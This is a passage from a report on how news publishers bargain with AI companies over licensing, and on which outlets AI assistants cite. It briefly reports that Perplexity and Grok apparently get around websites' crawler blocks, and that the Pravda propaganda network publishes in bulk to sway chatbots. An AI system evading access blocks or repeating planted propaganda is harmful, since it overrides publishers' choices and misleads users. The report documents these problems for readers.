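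All of this gain comes from overlap in the outlets' coverage. If they covered completely different subjects, each worth 41.7 to the company, each outlet could withhold that full value alone and would gain nothing by joining the others.

The results change a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Value withheld | Payment after an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| One outlet refuses and the other two sign | 5 | 2.5 |
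| The same, but the outlet has exclusive reporting worth another 40 | 45 | 22.5 |
| All three refuse together | 125 | 62.5 |
| All three refuse, but the company has a free source worth 100 | 25 | 12.5 |
| One outlet bargains while the other two hold out | 100 | 50 |

Exclusive reporting helps a publisher only until other outlets repeat the facts. If only one newspaper covers a town council, it can withhold nearly all the information an AI assistant could use to answer questions about that council. But few people ask such questions, so the newspaper's share may be less than the cost of a contract.

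Free sources, such as official documents and foreign newspapers, are probably the biggest problem for publishers who want to refuse together. In the table, one such source cuts the group's payment by four-fifths. A group therefore has to include almost everyone who reports the same news.

The group also has to stop its members from leaving. An outlet that leaves and signs alone could get 50, compared with 20.8 from a joint deal. But the company would pay 50 only if it believed the other two would hold out. If it expects all three to sign separately, each again gets 2.5. The members therefore need a contract or law that penalizes leaving, or at least a strong reason to trust each other.

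### Denmark negotiates as one

The Danish Press Publications' Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) comes closest to representing an entire news industry. It licenses its members' rights together and shares out the income. Its members include the public broadcasters DR and TV 2 as well as newspapers, magazines and online outlets. *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* (Rønde, 2026) puts its share of the Danish news industry at 99%.

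Danish law lets the culture ministry approve collective organisations to grant "extended" licences, which also cover publishers that haven't joined, unless they object. A platform can then license a whole country's news in one contract. The ministry approved DPCMO in September 2023 to license online uses of press articles. *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* (Foged, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the ministry gave a collective organisation the first approval for an extended licence covering text and data mining and AI tools. Such a licence makes buying easier for AI companies, but a deal still depends on their willingness to buy.

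The search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant have signed interim agreements with DPCMO for the news snippets in their results, according to the Reuters Institute. The agreements aren't final because DPCMO and Google disagree about what the content is worth. DPCMO has also arranged for ProRata to build a Danish chatbot that draws only on licensed content.

DPCMO has had much less success with LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network. In September 2022 LinkedIn said it was just starting to analyse how Danish journalism appeared on its service, and in late November it still needed more time. DPCMO offered an interim licence under which LinkedIn would acknowledge the publishers' rights and pay a minimum fee without setting a precedent, but LinkedIn did not agree. In October 2023 DPCMO took the dispute to Denmark's copyright licensing tribunal. It asked for data on how LinkedIn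 and its users used Danish articles, and for at least 5% of LinkedIn's relevant revenue, with a minimum of 10 million kroner (about €1.3 million) a year.

The tribunal rejected both claims in June 2025 (Ophavsretslicensnævnet, *Sag nr. 126*, 2025). It accepted LinkedIn's statement that the company itself didn't use Danish publishers' articles. LinkedIn's users did share them, but the tribunal doubted that EU law allowed Denmark to make a platform liable to press publishers for its users' posts. Almost the entire industry had acted together, but it lost because it couldn't show that LinkedIn owed it anything. DPCMO had to pay half the costs of the proceedings and has since taken LinkedIn to court.

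OpenAI told the Danish publishers' group DPCMO that it "would not prioritise Denmark" for negotiations, according to the group's account in the Law Society Gazette's *Danish media publishers to sue OpenAI*. In February 2025 the culture minister appointed a mediator, who had to step down because OpenAI refused to take part. DPCMO said in July 2025 that it was suing (Kroet, 2025, *Danish publishers sue OpenAI after failing to strike rights deal*) and announced the case itself in February 2026.

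The lawsuit depends partly on a gap in the law. The EU's text and data mining exception didn't become part of Danish law until the summer of 2023, so OpenAI would have had no Danish exception to rely on for earlier copying. DPCMO says that its members had no way to opt out before then, and that OpenAI trained on their work until at least the summer of 2024. DPCMO also objects to what ChatGPT reproduces in its answers. As in the Getty case in London, a lot may depend on where OpenAI made its copies. The tribunal's reasoning about LinkedIn is less of an obstacle here, because this case concerns OpenAI's own copying and not its users' posts.

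OpenAI said in 2025 that, as a result of its talks with DPCMO, "we do not use its members' content for search results or training". DPCMO's claim covers training up to 2024, so both statements could be true.

Danish publishers can withhold nearly all Danish journalism, but this puts little pressure on OpenAI, which has more than a billion users, at most a few million of them in Denmark. OpenAI can tolerate weaker answers about Danish politics more easily than Danish newspapers can tolerate years of litigation. Staying united has also meant that, when the Reuters Institute's article appeared in spring 2026, no Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI, while large publishers in France, Germany and Spain did.

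Collective bodies elsewhere have mainly dealt with Google over search. Google (2023) described licences with more than 350 French publications, including one agreement through a collective society, and a payment to the German collective Corint Media. It said the Corint payment was in line with its agreements with many other German publishers. If so, bargaining together didn't raise the price there, though this is Google's own account of a provisional settlement.

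### SPUR and RSL

At an industry conference in 2025, Jon Slade, the chief executive of the Financial Times, called for a "NATO for news". The result was the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) coalition, which the FT, the BBC, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News launched on 26 February 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*). The Belgian-based group Mediahuis and France's CMA Media (unrelated to the British regulator) later joined as founding members. SPUR added 30 members at a congress in Marseille, bringing the total to 36, and had more than 80 by October.

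The comparison with NATO overstates what SPUR's members have committed to. They haven't promised to refuse a deal together, whereas NATO's members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. SPUR doesn't sell licences, and each member can make its own deals, as the BBC, the Guardian and the Telegraph each did with Apple in November. SPUR aims to shape the conditions under which publishers can control and monitor AI companies' use of their work, according to the SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions*.

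SPUR has produced one technical standard, for records of how AI products use articles, and has announced no payments. The standard may still help its members, because a publisher that can see how often an assistant uses its articles can ask for a better price, even if it negotiates alone. A common standard also saves AI companies from building a different reporting system for each publisher. But in the three-outlet example, better records would help an outlet prove that it contributes 5 without making it harder to replace.

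Really Simple Licensing (RSL) goes further in principle, because its standard lets a website set machine-readable terms for AI use rather than only allow or block bots. Publishers that adopt it can also join the RSL Collective, which launched in September 2025 and plans to offer AI companies a blanket licence to all its members' content for a single price.

Bargaining through a collective would save a lot of paperwork and benefit small publishers most. If 1,500 publishers each signed with six AI companies, they would need 9,000 contracts. If each publisher and each company signed once with the collective instead, they would need 1,506.

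According to its co-founder Doug Leeds, the Collective had about 1,500 members by spring 2026, including the Guardian, the Associated Press, USA Today, People Inc., Reddit and Wikipedia. They were still reviewing the licensing plan, which was not yet active. Members would be able to withdraw particular content, or stay out of a licence with a particular AI company, at any time. This probably helps with recruitment, but it weakens the threat of joint refusal, because the most valuable members can always leave for a private deal, and several of them already have one.

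A well-funded collective can also be strong in court, as GEMA showed against OpenAI in Munich, though its case over song lyrics was easier than most cases over news articles would be.

### Britain's rules for Google

The CMA's June 2026 decision requires Google to offer an opt-out from its AI features. The CMA can impose such rules because it has designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which means that Google has substantial and entrenched market power there. The designation doesn't imply that Google has broken the law, so the CMA can act before a publisher proves any harm in court.

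The opt-out makes a refusal more credible because a publisher can now leave the AI summaries without damaging its ordinary search listing. But each publisher still withholds its articles alone. In the example, the rule lets each outlet withhold its own 5 but doesn't help the three withhold 125 together.

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? told the CMA that it should speed up its work on fair terms for publishers. DMG Media and others doubted that publishers could bargain well without such terms. In January, the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) had said that the regulator would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to act on fair terms. In June the CMA still held that the opt-out would help to correct the imbalance in bargaining power, but said it would bring the work on fair terms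 forward "if needed". Unless it does, a decision on payment will not come before 2027.

It also left a gap by letting Google use copies of an opted-out site's articles found in open-source datasets, although Google may not pay another company to crawl the site. The Financial Times, the Guardian's owner and many others objected. The CMA replied that such datasets are available to anyone. That is true, but an article that a publisher has withheld from Google's crawler can still reach Google's models if a public archive has copied it.

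Google objects that the rules could restrict it more heavily than its close AI rivals. The objection has some merit, since OpenAI faces no equivalent British requirement. But the regulator singled out Google because it controls the search engine that most British publishers depend on, which OpenAI does not.

On 17 June the CMA added a second rule. Its *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and to give publishers notice of important changes. This should make it harder for Google to quietly punish a publisher that refuses a deal. During the first year, Google must also report to the CMA every six months on how it is complying with the opt-out rule.

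British regulation has already helped publishers elsewhere. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Google had decided to offer its AI search opt-out worldwide. Google has also softened its language about payment, though the new wording doesn't commit it to anything specific. In a policy paper on AI governance in the US, published later that month, it accepted the need for a "new value exchange" with publishers, according to *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026).

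British copyright policy is less settled. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception that would let AI companies train on published work unless the owner had opted out, much like the EU's. Artists and news publishers objected strongly, and ministers backed away from it. In its June 2026 decision, the CMA described the government's work on the subject as "separate and ongoing". The choice matters for bargaining because a broad exception would let companies other than Google train on articles for free whenever a publisher had failed to opt out correctly. Under a rule requiring permission first, they would need each publisher's agreement.

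### Europe: competition law and a right to negotiate

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation of Google in December 2025. It was concerned that publishers couldn't keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and it is also examining Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI, according to the Chinese trade report *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (CBINEWS, 2026). The new opt-out may help Google address the first concern, but it wouldn't settle whether Google owes anything for the period when publishers had no real choice.

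In a separate case in July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, including €460 million for favouring its own services, such as shopping and hotel results, in search. The European Publishers Council's *Leading European Publishers Welcome European Commission's DMA decision Against Google for Self-Preferencing* (2026) also welcomes the decision for applying the non-discrimination principle to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Applying the principle to these features could help publishers more than the fine, none of which goes to them. Enforcement also carries political risk, and Computerworld's *Google får ny kæmpebøde af EU* (2026) reported that everyone was waiting to see how President Trump would react.

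A court ruling about Meta is probably the most useful European development for joint bargaining. Italian law requires online platforms to negotiate payment with press publishers and to hand over the data needed to calculate it. Platforms may not make a publisher's content less visible in search results during the talks. If the talks fail, the communications regulator AGCOM sets the payment. Meta challenged this system, and on 12 May 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that rules like these can be compatible with EU law (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23*, 2026).

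The court set three conditions. The payment must be for permission to use the articles, publishers must be free to refuse permission or grant it for free, and a platform that doesn't use the articles must not have to pay. An Italian court will check whether Italy's law meets them.

These powers address several weaknesses publishers face when they bargain alone. The court noted that only the platforms know how much revenue they earn from using articles, so publishers can't price their work without the platforms' data. The ban on reducing visibility removes one way platforms can put pressure on a publisher during talks. A regulator that sets the price can also consider what journalism as a whole is worth to a platform, rather than what the platform would lose if one newspaper left. In the example, the regulator could award an outlet more than 2.5 even if the outlet had no allies.

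The ruling doesn't settle how this would apply to AI. Advocate General Szpunar thinks the press publishers' right can cover a chatbot's answers but not training. If the court agrees with him in the Like Company case, a country could require talks over AI answers that reuse articles, but not over training or answers that give only the facts.

Spain has used competition law for a similar purpose. In December 2025, its competition authority closed a case against Google after the company made binding commitments to improve its negotiations with publishers over extended news previews (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2026, *CNMC closes competition proceedings against Google after accepting binding commitments*).

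Publishers in the US have had less help from the authorities. Google defeated a lawsuit by two local publishers who accused it of using its search monopoly to take their content. The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026) describes the ruling as a setback for the magazine publisher Penske, which has a parallel lawsuit before the same judge. The Justice Department supports OpenAI's fair use defence in the New York Times case and told the court that AI training is a matter of national security, according to Constantin's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (2026).

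### Making companies pay: Australia, Canada and India

Some governments have tried to set up payments directly. Australia and Canada passed their laws before most people used AI assistants and aimed them at search and social media, but the laws show how technology companies respond to such measures.

| Scheme | Who sets the price if talks fail | Can a publisher stay out? | How a company can avoid paying |
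|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's bargaining code (2021) | An arbitrator, who picks one side's final offer | Yes | Stop carrying news |
| Canada's Online News Act (2023) | An arbitrator, unless the company wins an exemption | Yes | Stop carrying news |
| India's proposal (2025) | A committee appointed by the government | No | Not train commercial AI on protected work |

When an arbitrator must choose one side's offer and can't set a compromise, both sides have a reason to make moderate offers, because an extreme one is likely to lose. In Australia, the threat of this kind of arbitration was enough to get Google and Facebook to sign deals with many publishers, including the public broadcaster, the ABC. The government never formally applied its bargaining code to any company. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it wouldn't renew its deals.

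In Canada, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram from August 2023 instead of paying for it. Google negotiated an exemption for about 100 million Canadian dollars a year, well below the 172 million the government had sought, according to the Falls Church News-Press' *Google Agrees to Pay Canadian Media for News* (2023). The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, called the deal "a very big win" for Canadian publishers. They did get more from Google than from Meta, but the fixed sum also capped what Google would owe.

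Google also tested how much it needs news in Denmark by hiding Danish news from 1% of its users there in late 2024, according to Danske Medier's *Medierne besvarer spørgsmål, mens Googles eksperiment fortsætter* (2024). After the wider European test that this was part of, Google reported that removing news had made no measurable difference to its advertising revenue. Publishers can reply that people might come to trust a search engine less if news disappeared for good, which a short test on a few users wouldn't detect. Still, the result suggests that publishers bargaining as a group may not get a company to give in quickly.

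An AI company's threat to drop news may be weaker than Facebook's. Facebook can fill a feed with family photographs, but an AI assistant without news has to refuse questions about current events or answer them badly. Suzgun and colleagues found that models do much worse on news questions without web search. An AI company is more likely to drop only the outlets that a law requires it to pay for, and use others instead.

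Governments can also remove platforms' incentive to drop news. In December 2024 Australia proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by paying publishers but couldn't avoid by blocking news. However, the charge looks more like a tax than a price for journalism, so it's a poor guide to what any article is worth.

India's proposal is the most direct attempt to cover AI. In December 2025 a government committee recommended letting AI developers train on any work they can lawfully access, in return for royalties based on the developers' revenue. A central body would collect the money and pass it on to rights holders, who could not refuse. This would solve the problem of defecting members, because no publisher could hold out or undercut the rest. But publishers could no longer make access conditional on links, corrections or accurate attribution, which public broadcasters want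 at least as much as money. European countries probably couldn't copy the scheme for press publishers' online rights, because the court required that publishers be free to refuse.

### Is a publishers' alliance a cartel?

Joint refusal works by ending competition between publishers, so competition law is an obstacle. In the three-outlet example, the price rises from 7.5 to 62.5 although the journalism is no better. A regulator would fine petrol stations for a similar agreement. The AI company might pass the higher cost on to its users or use less news.

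Publishers answer that the buyers are already concentrated. David Buttle of SPUR, speaking to the Reuters Institute in a personal capacity, described them as "a handful of players with endless resources". If a few buyers can play hundreds of sellers off against each other, the low price reflects the buyers' bargaining power as well as competition, and letting the sellers combine may bring it closer to what the journalism is worth. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how high the price should go, since 62.5 is no more obviously fair than 7.5.

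Denmark's law offers a compromise. DPCMO has to negotiate in good faith and license on objective, non-discriminatory terms. If a company thinks DPCMO's terms are unreasonable, it can ask the tribunal to set them, including the price, and the tribunal should consider both competition and the public interest. The tribunal can't grant the licence itself, so the publishers keep their right to refuse. SPUR's members set their prices separately, so it runs less risk of breaking competition law but has less power to raise prices.

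Joint deals can also favour large publishers. If payments depend on audience size or the number of journalists, most of the money goes to established groups, and a new local website may get too little to hire anyone. Canada limited this somewhat by capping the public broadcaster's share of Google's money at 7% and other broadcasters' at 30%, which left the rest for newspapers and online outlets. Extended licences like Denmark's can include small publishers that never joined the negotiations. A small publisher is still arguably better off with payments that favour incumbents than under the present system of private deals, in which it usually gets nothing.

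Large AI companies could benefit in the same way. A flat licence fee that is trivial for Google could keep a startup out of the market, leaving publishers with even fewer buyers. Fees based on revenue, as in India's proposal, avoid most of this problem.

Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google employee who advises Mediahuis, doubts that regulators will save the news industry and thinks publishers should look honestly at which of their content is useful and valuable. The example gives his view some support, because an outlet that bargains alone and adds exclusive reporting worth 40 gets 22.5, slightly more than the 20.8 it would get from a joint deal for three outlets with interchangeable news. But investigations cost far more to produce than routine reports.

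## Which news outlets do AI answers draw on, and why?

When people ask about British news, AI products rely heavily on a few well-known outlets, and the most-cited outlet varies by product. In autumn 2025 ChatGPT cited the Guardian in more than half of its answers and never cited the BBC, the country's most widely used news source. The BBC is absent mostly because it refuses to let some AI companies use its content. The Guardian's lead is harder to explain, because its licence with OpenAI is one of several possible causes.

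### A hundred questions about British news

These results come from the British think tank IPPR. Its researchers Roa Powell and Carsten Jung tested four AI products in October and November 2025. They had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 100 random news queries, on subjects from politics to celebrities and sport. They turned personalisation off and analysed more than 2,500 links in the answers. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the 100 queries.

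The percentages of answers in this table come from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), and the shares of links come from Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026).

| Product | Most-cited news outlet | Answers that cited it | Its share of links to news outlets | Answers that cited the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% | 0% |
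| Google AI Overviews | The BBC | 52.5% | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | The BBC | 36% | 31% | 36% |

On average, each product's top outlet received 34% of its links to journalism, about four times as many as the runner-up. ChatGPT relied most on the Guardian, followed by Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times. It cited the Telegraph in 4% of answers, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. Journalism of all kinds made up 40% of the four products' sources, and government websites made up 23%.

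With 100 queries, the 58% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so ChatGPT and Gemini may well cite the Guardian equally often. The BBC's zeros are more precise. If ChatGPT cited the BBC in 3% of answers overall, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no BBC citations in 100 answers. IPPR's headline that ChatGPT draws more on GB News than on the BBC is true, but it depends on three answers.

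IPPR counted only links in the text of an answer, because those at the bottom may not have contributed to it. This method measures which sources a product cites, and these can differ from the sources it used. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reported that AI search tools often cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. A newspaper that republishes another outlet's report may therefore get some of the credit due to that outlet.

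### Why two products left out the BBC

Google offers the best comparison, because it runs both Gemini and AI Overviews. AI Overviews cited the BBC's journalism in about half of their answers, while Gemini cited it in none. If the journalism had been hard to find or irrelevant to the questions, it should have been missing from both.

When IPPR ran its test, Google let publishers use the Google-Extended setting to keep their pages out of Gemini, but gave them no comparable way to leave AI Overviews. The BBC's decision to refuse AI crawlers is therefore by far the most likely reason it was absent from Gemini.

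OpenAI has more or less confirmed the same explanation for ChatGPT. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" that don't want their content in ChatGPT's answers. The spokesperson also says that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources relevant to each question, and that OpenAI is the only major AI company with partnerships with leading UK publishers. That last claim was doubtful by then, since Google had announced a paid AI pilot with the Guardian seven weeks earlier. The spokesperson doesn't say whether ChatGPT favours OpenAI's partners.

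Perplexity cited the BBC in more than a third of its answers even though the BBC had blocked its crawlers and threatened to sue. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity says that it respects robots.txt but also uses other companies' crawlers, and that it has changed its agreements with those companies so that their crawlers respect the file too.

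Later evidence suggests that the BBC's position hardly changed over the winter. In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, whose questions all came from BBC articles, Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did. Grok cited it most often, but the researchers note that, according to the security firm DataDome, a single request to Grok to open a page produced 16 requests from 12 internet addresses, none of which identified itself as Grok. Grok may therefore have cited the BBC more often because it is less strict about obeying websites' blocks.

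### Do licences explain the Guardian's lead?

The Guardian signed its licence with OpenAI in February 2025, eight months before IPPR's test. IPPR suggests that such deals are one reason AI companies draw on some outlets more than others, and warns that the deals could shut out smaller publishers. But the Guardian had an even larger share of Gemini's news links than of ChatGPT's, and Google, which makes Gemini, is not a party to the OpenAI licence.

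Gemini is an imperfect control because Google has its own deal with the Guardian. In *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, Stein and Zaidi (2025) announced on 10 December 2025 that the Guardian was among the publishers in Google's new commercial pilot, which they described as a way to test features in Google News. Gehan, in *Google Strikes Tough Negotiating Stance With Publishers on AI Licensing*, reports that the pilot also offers publishers promotion in Gemini. The announcement came after IPPR's test, but Google and the Guardian could have been working together earlier.

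A simpler explanation, which fits all four products, is that each drew most on the largest free, reputable British news site it could use. That was the BBC for AI Overviews and Perplexity, and the Guardian for ChatGPT and Gemini, which could not use the BBC. If so, the Guardian owes its lead largely to the BBC's refusal, and might have had much of that lead without any licence.

There is better evidence for the effect of licences in a larger dataset. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from March to May 2025. They came from a website where people ask their own questions, see answers from two AI models and choose the better one. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets, and the three companies' models favoured very different ones:

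| Outlet's share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 22.8% | Below 1% | 1.5% |
| Associated Press | 12.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Financial Times | 7.0% | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Axios | 6.7% | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| BBC | 0.8% | Below 1% | 3.2% |
| New York Times | Below 0.5% | Below 1% | 1.7% |

At least eight of the ten news sites that OpenAI's models cited most belonged to publishers that had signed content deals with the company, including the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios, Time and Le Monde. Those eight sites received 37% of the models' news citations. Of the eight, only the Associated Press was among the 20 sites that Google's or Perplexity's models cited most. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, was in Perplexity's top 20 but not in OpenAI's.

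Licensing could explain these gaps, because it lets OpenAI use paywalled articles. Fame can't easily explain them, since the Financial Times is equally famous whichever company's model answers. OpenAI may also have sought deals with outlets that its search already favoured. Yang warns that the data can't show what caused the differences.

A licence doesn't guarantee citations, though. News Corp's contract with OpenAI covers the Sun, which appeared in only 1% of ChatGPT's answers in IPPR's test. It also covers the Wall Street Journal, which was missing from OpenAI's top 20 in Yang's data.

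### Search ranking and paywalls

An assistant can cite only what its search finds, so ranking must matter, but ranking well on Google doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will cite a publisher. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. OpenAI builds its own search index and can change how it selects pages without announcing it.

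IPPR warned that AI products' choice of sources can change overnight. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell within days in August 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Contracts and paywalls rarely change that quickly, so the AI companies' own adjustments probably explain at least some of the pattern. IPPR's exact percentages may already be out of date, even if the reasons behind them still hold.

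Paywalls explain some of IPPR's results. The Guardian and the Independent are free to read, while the Telegraph, which ChatGPT seldom cited, charges for most of its journalism. But the Financial Times has one of the strictest paywalls in Britain and was still among ChatGPT's top four sources, most likely because OpenAI has licensed its content. The Sun and the Daily Mail publish a great deal for free but hardly appeared. Either they had refused access, or ChatGPT's search tends to select other kinds of newspaper.

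A paywall also does more to keep an outlet's name out of AI answers than to keep its reporting out. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked models with web search about 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. The answers covered at least some of an article's distinctive reporting about as often when it was behind a paywall (64%) as when it was free (70%). For paywalled articles, the model had usually found another outlet's free version of the story. In some cases it cited the paywalled page and reproduced long passages, which suggests that paywalls don't always stop AI companies' software.

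### A comparison that could separate the causes

IPPR collected data at a single point in time, when the Guardian was licensed, free to read, famous and no longer competing with the BBC. To separate the effect of the licence from the other factors, researchers would have to follow the same outlets before and after one of them signs a licence.

Two recent deals could help researchers test whether a licence changes how often an AI cites a publisher. OpenAI announced its licence with Le Figaro on 18 November 2026. *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN* (Keys, 2026) reports that CNN had agreed a month earlier to give Google access to its content for AI training and features in return for payment. Researchers who had put the same French news questions to ChatGPT every week since October could use the method that Zhao and Berman applied to blocking, comparing the change in ChatGPT's citations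 of Le Figaro with the change for a similar newspaper that has no licence. They could also put the questions to Perplexity. If Le Figaro gained just as much there, the cause would be something other than OpenAI's licence, perhaps a run of good stories.

Even this comparison wouldn't separate two effects of a licence, which usually gives the AI company both access to the articles and a commercial reason to show them. To separate them, researchers would need a publisher that unblocks crawlers without being paid. The broadcasters in the EBU's 2025 study did this for the test, but the EBU didn't publish results for the same questions with the blocks in place.

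No one appears to have published a before-and-after study of this kind. Ponsford reports that Google has offered confidential deals to most of the major publishers, so it is also becoming harder to find British newspapers that certainly have no deal. AI companies could answer the question by disclosing whether their software favours licensed articles. IPPR wants them to attach "nutrition labels" to AI news to show people where answers come from.

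### Is AI more concentrated than other ways of getting news?

Newspapers and search engines also direct much of the public's attention to a few brands. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used IPPR's figures to compare AI products with older ways of getting news. The media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

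HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

Each *s* is one outlet's percentage share. Ten outlets with 10% each would give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a single outlet with the whole market would give 100² = 10,000. Economists often call a market highly concentrated when the total is above about 2,000. In AI Overviews, the BBC's 41% share alone contributes 41² = 1,681.

Nielsen found AI products far more concentrated than any older route to news, including search, social media, news aggregators, television and printed newspapers. They were even more concentrated than online news people reached by going directly to a site. Nielsen also cites a French study by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch that found a concentration level of around 2,000.

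Nielsen acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. Most of the older figures come from 2017 and track what people read, while IPPR recorded responses to invented queries. The index also describes each AI product separately. If half the country used ChatGPT and the other half used AI Overviews, the public as a whole would draw on a wider mix of news than either group, though each person's mix would still be narrow.

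### Other countries and languages

No Canadian news organisation had a licence with a major AI company when Bridgman and Owen ran their study in early 2026, so Canada shows how models treat outlets when none is licensed. The researchers asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian stories, with web search turned off. The models named an outlet as a source in 761 cases. CBC News accounted for 238 of these (31%), The Globe and Mail for 93, the Toronto Star for 10 and the Montreal Gazette for one. CBC's share is close to the 34% that IPPR found in Britain, so a single outlet can evidently dominate without a licence.

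Grok produced 95% of those mentions, so this result depends heavily on one company. Without web search, the result also reflects training data more than retrieval. Claude more often recommended outlets that a user could check, and it also mostly recommended well-known national outlets such as CBC, the Globe and Mail, and CTV.

In the separate test with web search, 52% of answers linked to at least one Canadian news site. No model named the outlet in its text more than 16% of the time when the researchers asked about a topic without requesting sources. The four models named it in 74% to 97% of answers when the question included the outlet's name and asked for citations. Bridgman and Owen reasonably conclude that the companies could make naming the source the default.

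People who ask questions in languages other than English often get English-language sources. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC services publish in other languages. For Hindi questions, the English Wikipedia was the most-cited site, with 3.1% of citations, against 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi-language outlet. For Russian questions, the English Wikipedia and the Guardian together had 5.4%, against 2.2% for RBC, the most-cited Russian-language outlet.

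If search systems index English pages more fully, that would explain this pattern without any block or licence. Topic matters too, since BBC Hindi covers more of the local and transport stories that models handle badly in every language. But search systems don't have to favour English sources. Claude cited Aaj Tak more than three times a day on average for Hindi questions.

### Local news

Local newspapers are at a disadvantage because few have licences and official sources often cover the same subjects. Searchable, a company that helps businesses appear in AI answers, asked five AI products 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities. Waugh (2026) reports in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* that the 30,000 prompts produced 244,725 citations.

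Even on these local questions, ChatGPT cited national newspapers (18.8%) almost as much as local ones (21.2%). Its 20 most-cited news sources included only one local title, Wales Online, in 18th place. Searchable also found that ChatGPT went to council or government sites for 81.3% of questions and to local news for just 0.9%. The two local news figures can't be measuring the same thing, and the 0.9% probably covers only questions about councils. At least one police website appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime.

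An official page is often the best source for a simple fact, such as the date of a council planning meeting, but a poor one for whether the council ignored residents' objections, because councils have little reason to publish criticism of themselves. An answer drawn only from official pages can be accurate and still omit the dispute that made the story newsworthy.

The Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?* warns that local outlets missing from AI products could become almost invisible. It supports IPPR's proposal for an independent taskforce to help broadcasters, newspapers and local outlets agree on collective licences. A licence would give AI companies permission to use local reporting, but Searchable's results suggest they would also have to rank it above the council's press releases.

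### What fills the gap

When an assistant can't use one source, it usually answers from whatever else its search finds. Suppose a search returns ten relevant pages: seven from reliable news outlets, two from official bodies and one from a propaganda site. If the publishers of five of the news pages block the assistant, five pages remain, and the propaganda site's share rises from one page in ten to one in five.

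How much this matters depends on how many reliable pages are left. For widely reported events, an assistant without the BBC can use Reuters instead. In IPPR's test, ChatGPT mostly replaced the BBC with the Guardian, Reuters and the Independent. In the February 2026 test, models that avoided the BBC still answered most questions about its articles correctly.

AI answers are more likely to draw on unreliable sites when few reliable outlets cover a subject. In October 2026, NPR found that ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local newspapers in about half of its answers on competitive races for the US House of Representatives, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. Few real newspapers have probably written about that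 candidate's plans for the cost of living, so a site created to promote the candidate has little competition. These gaps in coverage may be due more to the decline of local reporting than to publishers blocking AI access.

Foreign propaganda networks can exploit the same weakness by publishing in bulk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, describes the Pravda network. In February 2024, a French government agency exposed more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. Investigators later found that the network had published over 3.6 million articles that year. It had few human readers, so its main aim appeared to be influencing AI models. In a NewsGuard audit, ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

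### Is propaganda reaching AI answers at scale?

NewsGuard's one-third figure comes from questions about false claims. Yang's data comes from questions people chose to ask, so it is a better guide to ordinary answers. When OpenAI's models cited news outlets that had a quality rating, 96.2% of the citations went to high-quality outlets. The share was 92.2% for Google's models and 89.7% for Perplexity's. Yang's low-quality group is not limited to propaganda sites, and includes indiatimes.com, the web address of the Times of India.

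Yang also describes a study in which Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai tested Microsoft's Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. Copilot relied mainly on professional news outlets, especially British and American ones, in every language they tested. Deliberate disinformation was rare, and errors came more often from Copilot misreporting good sources.

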